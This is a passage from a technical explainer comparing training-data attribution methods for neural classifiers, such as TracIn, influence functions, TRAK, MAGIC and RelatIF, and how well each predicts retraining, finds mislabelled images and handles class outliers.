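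Castles look like churches to people too, so it isn't surprising that they are opponents. But no person would mistake broccoli for a chameleon. Given broccoli's score, the model probably encoded the two similarly, which a green colour or a bumpy texture could explain. Liu and Pruthi comment that the opponents show how well a chameleon blends in, which suggests a third possibility, that the model responds to the background. We can't tell from the pictures which explanation is right, just as we couldn't with the six cows on grass. We could test them by recolouring the chameleon or placing it on sand.

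Liu and Pruthi also compared the chameleon's proponents and opponents with its nearest neighbours in the network's representation. TracIn's proponents were similar images of the same class, and its opponents were similar images of other classes, as expected from the two factors in the formula.

The researchers also used the same scores to group the zucchini images by the similarity of their gradients. They first divided each gradient by its length so that the size of the error would not affect the grouping. The groups consisted of sliced zucchinis, piles of zucchinis, and zucchinis on pizzas. This grouping gives an overview of a whole class, whereas a list of proponents concerns only one prediction.

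Three proponents may account for very little of a prediction. A network that starts by giving a thousand classes equal probability has a loss of 6.9. If it ends by giving the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1, and the idealised scores of all the training images add up to 6.8, or about 0.000005 per image. The top three could have scores far above this average and still explain only a small part of the total. Garima and colleagues say that users should inspect enough influential examples to account for the loss. Printing the score under each image would at least let viewers see how far short of that the list falls.

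### Finding wrong labels

Garima and colleagues say that their applications, including ImageNet, are not meant as an evaluation. For that, they tested whether TracIn could find training images with wrong labels, using self-influence, the influence of a training image on the loss for that same image. At each checkpoint it is

$$\eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z) \rVert^2$$

which is the learning rate times the squared length of the image's own gradient. An image with a wrong label should have high self-influence, because it differs from the other images with that label, so other training images do little to lower its loss.

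"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" first trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. For 10% of the training images, it then replaced the label with the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability, producing plausible mistakes such as "dog" for a cat. A new network trained on these labels reached 87.0% accuracy on the test set, down from 93.4% with the correct labels. The paper then ranked the training images by self-influence and counted how many of the wrong labels appeared near the top. It compared TracIn with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an image, and representer points, which divide up the prediction instead of the loss.

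| Ranking | Share of wrong labels in the top 20% |
|---|---|
| TracIn | over 80% |
| Influence functions, representer points | under 50% |
| Random order (for comparison) | 20% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 5,000 had a wrong label and the top 20% contained 10,000 images. A person checking those 10,000 images would have found more than 4,000 wrong labels and at least 5,000 correct ones. Correcting the wrong labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

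Part of TracIn's advantage may come from also using checkpoints from earlier in training, when many of the wrong labels probably still had a high loss. By the end of training, the network reproduced 99.6% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so the gradients for most of the mislabelled images would have been small.

On MNIST, Garima and colleagues used a smaller network with 240,000 parameters, so they could include all the layers and compute the approximate score at every training step. TracIn again found more wrong labels than the other two methods. Computing the score at every step worked only slightly better than using checkpoints. They also tested the first-order approximation on 100 test images by comparing the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the approximation works on this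 small network for the effect of a whole minibatch, but it doesn't test the share given to each image in the minibatch.

TracIn's advantage is less clear in later tests of finding wrong labels. With 20% of the MNIST labels changed at random, Panda and colleagues found that TracIn did almost exactly as well as their own newer method and better than influence functions. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared methods on only 1,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they all did about equally well. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), which used even smaller datasets and 50 versions of the same network, the share of wrong labels found varied widely between versions. TracIn therefore seems good at finding wrong labels, but its lead over other methods in the original CIFAR-10 experiment may not be typical.

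High self-influence doesn't always mean a wrong label. Liu and Pruthi found that an image labelled "oscilloscope" that showed only the trace had high self-influence, while ordinary pictures of oscilloscopes with knobs and wires had low self-influence. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) proposes using self-influence to find images that conflict with a bias in the dataset. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a cow on a beach may have high self-influence for much the same reason as a mislabelled image. Deleting all the images with the highest self-influence would then remove some that could teach the classifier not to rely on grass.

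### Why this doesn't test the explanations

A score that is good at finding wrong labels may still be bad at explaining predictions. An explanation says that one image influenced the prediction for another image, whereas self-influence involves only one image. In the last-layer formula, the product of the representations becomes the squared length of a single representation. For the three training images in the example, at the later checkpoint:

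| Training image | Self-influence | Influence on the cat being explained |
|---|---|---|
| A, typical cat | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| B, odd cat | 2.592 | 0.216 |
| C, dog | 0.512 | −0.192 |

All the representations have the same length here, so ranking the images by self-influence is the same as ranking them by the size of the error. Recording how badly the network did on each image during training would give the same list. The similarity between different images could be wrong without changing this ranking, and that similarity makes A a better match than B for the cat being explained.

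Garima and colleagues also looked at the proponents and opponents directly. On MNIST, TracIn's proponents and opponents both resembled the digit being explained, while the representer method's opponents didn't always. On CIFAR-10, the cats and dogs TracIn selected seemed more consistent in type than those the other methods selected. But a training image can resemble the one being explained without having influenced the prediction, so these comparisons don't establish much either.

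Other researchers treat the search for wrong labels as a substitute for a better test. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses it when leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation, and stresses that its method was not designed to find wrong labels. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues, who include two of TracIn's authors, prefer to delete the top proponents or opponents, retrain the model, and check whether the prediction changes as it should.

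They applied this test to a small network that sorts news articles by topic, and it exposed a weakness in the last-layer shortcut:

| Layers used for the scores | Change in the prediction for the correct class after deleting proponents | After deleting opponents |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Last layer | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Deleting opponents should raise the prediction for the correct class, but the prediction fell when opponents were chosen by last-layer scores. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to cancellation. The scores of A, B and C add up to only 0.060, but their absolute values add up to 0.444. In the last layer, many training examples strongly change the same weights in opposite directions, so an example with a large score may have made little difference to the result.

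Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested several larger language models and concluded that cancellation is an unreliable guide to which layers to use. The middle layers worked best in their experiments. Both studies used text, so they don't show which layers are best for an image classifier. But they make it hard to rely on the wrong-label test alone, since TracIn's CIFAR-10 result of over 80% came from last-layer scores.

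## How else can influence be measured, and which scores agree with retraining?

The direct way to check influence scores is to leave images out of the training set, train again, and see whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. If $\ell(S)$ is the loss on the image being explained after training on the set $S$, the effect of leaving out a group of training images $G$ is

$$\ell(S \setminus G) - \ell(S)$$

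When the group contains one image, this is leave-one-out retraining. The effect is positive for proponents and negative for opponents. Removing near copies together can also reveal an effect that removing just one of them may hide.

Chance also affects training, which usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the images, so two runs on the same images give different losses. Averaging over many runs shows what a newly trained network would typically do. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the images shows what this particular network would have become with different training images. The two methods can give quite different answers, and some of the disagreement about influence scores comes from confusing them.

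### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to neural networks. Instead of removing an image, one lowers its weight in the average training loss by a tiny amount, calculates how the best parameters shift, and assumes that removing the image completely would shift them in proportion. For $n$ training images, this gives

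$$\ell(S \setminus z) - \ell(S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ and $g(z')$ are the loss gradients of the training image and the explained image, both at the final parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would rank images as TracIn does with only the final checkpoint. Including $H^{-1}$ shrinks the score if the parameter change would raise the loss on many other training images. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

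A very crude classifier shows what difference this makes. It uses only the background and has two parameters, one for meadows and one for beaches. Each parameter is the cow logit minus the dog logit for that background. The training set has 100 meadow photographs (80 cows and 20 dogs) and 10 beach photographs (8 cows and 2 dogs). After training, the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 on either background.

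| Removed photograph | Explained photograph | Product of gradients | Influence function | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a meadow | Cow in a meadow | −0.16 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Dog on a beach | Cow on a beach | −0.16 | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| Dog on a beach | Cow in a meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the gradients is the same for the first two rows, but removing the beach dog has ten times the effect because so few other photographs determine what the classifier does on beaches. The influence function estimates this difference correctly. Its estimates also add up fairly well for groups. The estimates for ten meadow dogs total −0.100, and removing all ten changes the loss by −0.105.

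The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The crude classifier meets these conditions, but deep networks have many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian also has a trillion entries for a million parameters, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They approximate $H^{-1}g(z')$ once for each explained image and multiply the result by the gradient of every training image. If the loss curves downwards in some directions, they add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal. This damping amounts to a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters.

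"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared its influence estimates with retraining on MNIST. For logistic regression, which is convex, the estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86. This was encouraging, but the comparison covered only one misclassified digit and the 100 training images with the most influence on it, whose effects should be easiest to predict. The retraining also started from the finished network rather than from scratch, which turned out to affect how well the estimates agree with retraining.

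### One fish, two classifiers

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to compare two classifiers that correctly recognised the same photograph of a fish. The training set had 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which scores a new image by its similarity to certain training images, measured here with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. The other was Inception v3, a deep network already trained on other images. Koh and Liang retrained only its last layer.

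For the SVM, the influential training images were those closest to the test photograph in pixel distance, and distant images had almost no effect. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. According to Koh and Liang, Inception's two most helpful images showed that it had picked up the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the SVM's two most helpful images matched the test photograph only superficially. Some of the training images that helped Inception most were dogs.

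How can a dog help a network recognise a fish? Suppose the representation has one number for orange and one for stripes, which usually rise and fall together, so that the Hessian is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The test fish has little orange but many stripes, (0.2, 1), and a training fish has the reverse, (1, 0.2). The dot product of their representations is 0.4, but with the inverse Hessian in between it is −1.2. The training fish makes the classifier put more weight on orange. Because most fish have both properties, the classifier then needs less weight on stripes, which makes its prediction for the test fish worse. An orange dog without stripes has the opposite effect. Influence functions can therefore make two images of the same class opponents, which last-layer TracIn could not do in a network like this.

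The comparison suggests that the SVM relied on the overall arrangement of colours and Inception on something closer to the appearance of a clownfish. The SVM's reliance on colour follows from its kernel, so it could be worked out without influential images. The evidence for Inception is two pictures and one test photograph, and Koh and Liang did not edit the fish to check which characteristics mattered. Inception's features came from its earlier training, so the 1,800 dog and fish images can show how the last layer used those features but not where they came from.

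Another of their experiments suggests caution when using influential images to infer which features matter. They altered one training image so slightly that it would look identical when stored with ordinary 8-bit colours, then retrained Inception's last layer. By choosing the image and the alteration separately for each test photograph, they made the network misclassify 335 of the 591 photographs it had classified correctly. When they altered ten training images for each test photograph, the network misclassified all but one of the 591. Ordinary photographs don't contain such deliberate alterations, but what makes a training image influential may still be invisible to a person.

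### Representer points

Representer points, a method from 2018, divide up the score for a class instead of estimating the effect of removal. Suppose training has minimised the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on the last layer's weights $W$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so the weights must equal a sum over the training images:

$$W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i e_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

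As before, $e_i$ is the error vector of training image $i$ and $r_i$ is its representation. Multiplying by the representation $r'$ of the explained image gives its logit for class $c$:

$$o_c = \sum_i -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, e_{i,c}\,(r_i \cdot r')$$

Each term is the contribution of one training image. For the three training images from the TracIn example, the contributions to the cat logit are in the ratio 0.6 (typical cat) to 3.6 (odd cat) to −3.2 (dog), so the odd cat again ranks first.

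The sum is exact if training reached the minimum. But an image's contribution differs from the effect of leaving it out, because removing it would also change the errors and representations of all the other images. The method also treats the representation as given, so it doesn't explain how the network came to encode grass.

### Datamodels and TRAK

One can also retrain many times and fit the scores to the results. *Datamodels* (2022) did this with a linear model. After training networks on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, one looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

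$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each image in the subset and a 0 for each image left out, and $f(S_j)$ is the output of the network trained on that subset. Each coefficient estimates how much including one training image raises the output, and the last term pushes small coefficients to zero.

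On CIFAR-10, adding up one number for each image in a new training subset predicted the average output of 100 retrained networks almost perfectly, though it isn't obvious that such a simple sum should predict anything about a deep network. The drawback is that 50,000 training images require 50,000 coefficients, and estimating them well takes thousands of training runs or more.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a cheaper method. It treats the network as if its output changed linearly with the parameters near their final values. Each image's gradient then serves as a list of features, and the network becomes a logistic regression on those features, for which statisticians have had a good approximation to leave-one-out retraining since 1981. TRAK shortens the gradients by random projection, as TracIn can, and scores training image $i$ by

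$$\phi(z')^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is the shortened gradient of the log-odds of the correct class, $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all the training images, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image $i$. The matrix $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$ serves a similar purpose to the inverse Hessian. In the example with two backgrounds, the meadow dog gets −0.008 and the beach dog −0.08, the same one-to-ten ratio as with influence functions. TRAK then averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and sets small scores to zero.

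### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, as a common test for such methods. It measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the training images. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its images' scores.

Suppose a method gives a tabby a score of 5, a Siamese 2, a terrier −3 and a poodle −1 for a photograph of a cat. Four networks, each trained on one cat and one dog, then give these (invented) outputs:

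| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual log-odds of "cat" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, poodle | 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Tabby, terrier | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Siamese, poodle | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Siamese, terrier | −1 | 4 | −0.5 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is 0.8 here, and the LDS is the average of this correlation over many test images. Perfect scores would give an LDS of 1, and random scores would give about 0. Only the order counts, so a method's LDS doesn't fall if its scores are all ten times too large.

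For the real test, Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of each training set, trained five networks on each half, and averaged their outputs. They did this for 2,000 test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10: networks used for the scores | CIFAR-10: LDS | ImageNet: networks used for the scores | ImageNet: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 20 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Influence functions | 1 | 0.037 | 20 | 0.037 |
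| Datamodels | 5,000 | 0.199 | 30,000 | 0.145 |
| TRAK | 20 | **0.271** | 100 | **0.188** |

TRAK took 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, while influence functions took two weeks. With 100 networks, TRAK scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10, though datamodels can outperform it with enough training runs.

TracIn's scores barely predict what happens on ImageNet when the classifier is retrained without half of the images. Its lists therefore don't show that the classifier would have been more confident about the chameleon if it had been trained without the broccoli image. The broccoli image's presence in the list may still indicate that the network encodes the two images similarly, since TracIn calculates that similarity from the network itself.

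Noise in the test makes all the figures lower than they should be. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained networks 40 times on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.4 times the variance between the average outputs for different halves. So retraining on the same images usually changed the output more than swapping half of them did.

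If $\lambda$ now stands for this ratio and $R$ for the number of runs averaged per subset, the noise multiplies a correlation by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

With $\lambda$ = 3.43 and five runs, the formula gives even perfect scores a correlation of only about 0.77. Dividing Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures by 0.77 gives roughly 0.35 for TRAK and 0.07 for TracIn. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations. The noise makes every method look worse than it is, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. It probably explains part of the difference between the datamodels' 0.199 and their near-perfect match in the original study, which averaged 100 runs per subset instead of five.

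A more serious objection is that the LDS depends on the scores of all the training images, while a person looks at only the top few. A method could put the right three images at the top and still get a low LDS because the rest are in the wrong order. Park and colleagues tested the top of the list directly with a network that matches photographs to captions. For each of 100 pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the total, and retrained ten times:

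| Removed examples | Fall in similarity between photograph and caption |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in the network's representation | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | no significant change |

TracIn also does badly on this network, which is not a classifier. The nearest neighbours resembled the test pairs but mattered much less than the examples TRAK chose. In one case, TRAK gave the nearest neighbour, a polar bear, a negative score.

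Resemblance can therefore make a list of examples look better than it is. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) shows the images that several methods selected for a frog, an airplane and a deer from CIFAR-10. KronInfluence, a version of influence functions, selected only frogs, airplanes and deer, while TRAK also selected dogs, birds and a horse. Most people would probably find KronInfluence's images more convincing, but that isn't evidence that its scores predict retraining better.

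### Following the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the starting parameters and the order of the images so that only the training data could change the result. They then calculated the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step to find how the final loss depends on the weight of each training image.

Unlike TracIn, MAGIC includes the effect of each training step on later ones. Suppose a network with one parameter, the cat logit, starts at 0 and trains on a tabby and then on a Siamese, with a learning rate of 1. The tabby raises the logit by 0.5. The Siamese then raises it by only 0.378, because the logit is already above 0. Without the tabby, the Siamese would have raised it by 0.5, so leaving out the tabby lowers the final logit by 0.378. TracIn counts only the tabby's own step, which is 0.5. MAGIC gives 0.382, close to the actual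 effect.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96 when Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the images. The earlier methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC (a more recent way to approximate influence functions), scored about 0.25. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Park and colleagues removed half of the images and averaged over several runs. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more images are removed, because it treats the effect of removal as proportional to the weight removed. Its LDS was clearly lower at 20% than at 1%.

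Explaining each image takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. That is reasonable for one puzzling prediction, but explaining 2,000 test images would take as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights given to training images have predictable effects, and many standard procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

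Still, MAGIC shows that the weak results of earlier methods were avoidable, because it can predict quite precisely how a particular deep network would have turned out, at least for small changes to the training data.

### Are influence functions wrong, or do they measure something else?

In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining and found that the estimates were often wrong for neural networks. The estimates' accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the test image.

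Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate but for a different quantity. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three of them come from what the formula describes:

- It describes a small move away from the finished network, while retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
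- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, any further training changes the network, whether or not an image is missing.

The other two parts are real approximation errors, which come from assuming that the effect is linear and from solving only roughly for the inverse Hessian. The first three parts were larger in the neural networks tested.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. If $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters and $f(\theta, x)$ for the network's output on image $x$, the response to removing an image $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

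$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how much the predictions on the $N$ training images have changed, the second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third is the damping. The result is a network that does worse on $z$ but otherwise stays as similar as possible to the trained one.

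They then removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST. The table shows how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss, as a correlation with each of three targets:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
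| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so most of the figures in the first two columns are compatible with no relation. The figures in the last column are clearly different. The two groups largely agree on the facts, since Bae and colleagues also found that influence functions failed to predict retraining.

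Bae and colleagues say that the new target, the proximal Bregman response, is good enough for many of the usual purposes, such as finding mislabelled images. Whether it is good enough for explaining a classifier depends on what one wants explained. Suppose a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, and its most influential image for some prediction is a cow in a meadow. The proximal Bregman response starts from the finished network and keeps its other predictions nearly fixed, so the changed network would still rely on grass. It therefore can't show whether the classifier would have learned to rely on grass without the meadow photograph, but it can show that the finished network handles that photograph and the image being classified similarly, which is useful to someone who only wants to know what the network does now.

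Even for that purpose, the strength of the damping is a problem. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the parameters closer to their trained values, which changes the target itself and could change which images rank highest. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ to make the calculation stable, and nothing about the explanation determines which value is right. The approximation also gets worse as one removes more images, and a model's reliance on a cue like grass probably comes from hundreds of photographs, not one. To find its source, one would still have to retrain without many of the meadow photographs, or use scores that have been shown to predict that kind of retraining.

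## Why do the same odd images explain so many predictions?

Lists of influential images often contain the same few training images, whichever prediction they are meant to explain. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) calls these images class outliers, meaning training images that have high loss because they are ambiguous, atypical or mislabelled. The researchers used influence functions, TracIn and datamodels to explain a classifier of dogs and fish, and the images that appeared in the most explanations usually had high loss. The two most frequent images for each method were hard even for a person to classify.

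The same odd images recur, at least for scores based on gradients, because a large error makes a long gradient, and a dot product grows with the length of both gradients. In the earlier TracIn example, the odd cat B outranked the typical cat A because its error was 18 times as large (0.90 against 0.05). A can outrank B only if its representation matches that of the photograph being explained more than 18 times as well as B's does.

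This hardly ever happens. Even if the explained photograph were an exact copy of A, the product of the representations for A would be 16, the highest possible value in this example, and B would still rank first unless its own product was below 0.89. So B would be the top proponent for nearly every cat, including A. Including earlier layers as well as the last doesn't remove the problem, because training passes the error back through all the layers, and a large error lengthens the gradient in each.

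An obvious remedy is to divide by the lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos\big(g(z), g(z')\big) = \frac{g(z) \cdot g(z')}{\lVert g(z) \rVert\,\lVert g(z') \rVert}$$

| Training image | Gradient length | TracIn score | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical cat | 0.28 | 0.036 | **0.75** |
| B, odd cat | 5.09 | **0.216** | 0.25 |
| C, dog | 2.26 | −0.192 | −0.50 |

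Now A ranks above B. With two classes, every error vector points in one of two opposite directions, so after the division only its sign matters. The rest of the score is the similarity of the representations (12/16, 4/16 and 8/16). The division makes the list easier to understand, but the score no longer measures how much a training image changed the prediction, since a training step on B still improves the prediction for the explained cat more than a step on A.

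### RelatIF

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) derives a similar correction for influence functions. Ordinary influence functions don't account for how much reweighting one training image disturbs the rest of the classifier. *RelatIF* limits this disturbance by looking for the training image whose reweighting would change the loss on the explained image the most if the parameters may move only a small distance $\delta$.

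Write $I(z, z') = g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$ for the influence of training image $z$ on the explained image $z'$. Changing the weight of $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ changes the loss on $z'$ by about $\epsilon\,|I(z, z')|$ and moves the parameters by about $\epsilon\,\lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert$. The largest change in weight within the limit is therefore $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every training image, the best choice is the image with the highest value of

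$$\frac{|I(z, z')|}{\lVert H^{-1} g(z) \rVert}$$

An outlier uses up its allowance with a tiny change in weight, so it loses its advantage.

Another version limits the expected squared change in the loss, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, instead of the distance the parameters move. Its score is

$$\frac{|I(z, z')|}{\sqrt{I(z, z)}}$$

where $I(z, z)$ is the training image's self-influence, calculated here with influence functions. Both scores rank images by the size of a cosine. The parameter version uses the angle between the explained image's gradient and the parameter shift that the training image causes. The loss version uses the angle between the two gradients after adjusting both for the curvature of the loss. Without the curvature, both would give the same ranking as the gradient cosine, apart from the sign.

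Barshan and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network with 24,234 parameters and 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They found the five strongest proponents for each of 10,000 test images. With influence functions, these 50,000 places went to only 4,869 different training images, so each appeared in about ten lists on average. The network gave these images' labels a mean probability of 0.511. With RelatIF, there were 26,430 different images with a mean probability of 0.928. (The paper's table has slightly different figures for the two versions, 26,381 and 26,550 images with probabilities of 0.910 and 0.920.)

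Variety alone would be easy to achieve by picking images at random, so the researchers also checked whether RelatIF's choices affected the predictions. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST, removed the top proponent for a test digit, and retrained with the same random seed. The table gives averages over 100 test digits:

| How the removed image was chosen | Change in loss on the test digit | Distance the parameters moved | Overall change in training losses |
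|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, parameter version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, loss version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's images had about 80% of the effect on the test digit and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. The standard errors in the first column are around 0.0025, so the order of the methods there is uncertain, but the difference in side effects is clear. The experiment used logistic regression, which is the easy case for influence functions, so the result may not hold for deep networks.

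RelatIF's lists also looked more sensible. In a test with text, a network correctly classified the surname "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top proponents by ordinary influence were Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as "Bakai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov", which makes the shared feature easy to spot. The feature that mattered is harder to identify in images. For a red truck that the CIFAR-10 network classified as a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shade and shape, so a viewer can't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

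### Do the selected images at least look right?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for a score that is supposed to find similar training examples:

- **Model randomisation.** Rank the training examples once with the trained network and once with an untrained one. The two rankings should be nearly unrelated, since otherwise the score hardly depends on what the network learned.
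- **Identical class.** The top-ranked example should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- **Identical subclass.** Merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a network on those. If the explained image is a cat, the top-ranked example should also be a cat and not just another member of the merged class.

They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements. These are some of the results, averaged over all the experiments:

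| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs (for images, pixels) | failed | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine between last-layer representations | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 70% | 40% |
| RelatIF, loss version | passed | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient cosine | passed | **99.6%** | **75%** |

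The gradient dot product is TracIn computed at only the final checkpoint. By then, the errors on typical images have mostly shrunk, so the outliers stand out. Few CIFAR-10 training images had very long gradients, but influence functions and the dot product selected almost only those. Hanawa and colleagues found that the angle between the gradients had a negligible effect on which images were selected.

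To explain why the gradient cosine did so well, they used a linear classifier, for which it splits into two factors:

$$\cos(e, e')\,\cos(r, r')$$

This is the last-layer TracIn formula with both products replaced by cosines. As in TracIn, two images with the same label never have opposing errors, which gives same-class images an advantage. With cosines, other images can no longer overcome that advantage by having a large error. The errors alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the score also needs the rest of the gradient to match a cat image with another cat image.

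Much of the near-perfect result on the identical class test therefore comes from the formula. The test also penalises some informative answers. The sunglasses image that was a proponent for the zucchini had the wrong label, but it showed that the seatbelt mattered. A method that ranked this image first would fail the test. Hanawa and colleagues present the two class tests as checks of plausibility, which is whether an explanation can convince a user. Only the model randomisation test checks whether an explanation reflects the model, and a score can pass it by differing from the score an untrained network would give.

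These results still influence which method researchers choose. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, chose the gradient cosine partly because of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) includes unit-length gradients among the established options for language models.

### When the odd examples are the explanation

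Suppressing outliers is a drawback when an outlier is the reason for a prediction. To measure this, Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules in a set of text messages that a network had to classify as spam or non-spam. For example, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them as spam and 22 as non-spam. After checking that the network had learned the rule, they explained its predictions for French messages and counted how many of the training messages listed in each explanation were also in French. A good list should contain French spam, which supports the prediction, and some of the 22 exceptions, which oppose it.

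These are their results for lists of five examples:

| Method | Similarity to the explained image | Overlap between two lists | Share of examples covered by the planted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.14 | **0.80** |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| RelatIF | **0.76** | **0.03** | 0.30 |

RelatIF's examples were more similar to the explained image and varied more from one prediction to the next, but they mostly missed the rule. With lists of two, its share was 0.20, compared with 0.76 for influence functions.

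The original table's caption labels all the results as image classification, but the paper describes planted rules only for the text messages. A later paper by the same researchers gives figures for each rule, which average 0.80 for influence functions, 0.75 for datamodels and 0.27 for RelatIF. The last column therefore almost certainly comes from text, and it shouldn't be cited as a result about images. The similarity column also favours RelatIF somewhat, because it measures cosines between representations, which are close to what RelatIF uses to choose its examples.

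Nematov and colleagues attribute this result to RelatIF treating high-loss examples as undesirable, since the examples covered by a rule, especially the exceptions, have high loss. This seems right about the exceptions but slightly overstates what the method does, because dividing by the gradient's length removes an outlier's advantage without penalising it. If the explained photograph were odd in the same way as B, with a representation product of 15 for B and 4 for A, the gradient cosines would be 0.94 for B and 0.25 for A, and B would rank first. The French messages must have ranked below other messages with even higher scores. This may be because the network's later layers encode all confidently recognised spam in much the same way, so that ordinary spam matches a French message as closely as other French spam does.

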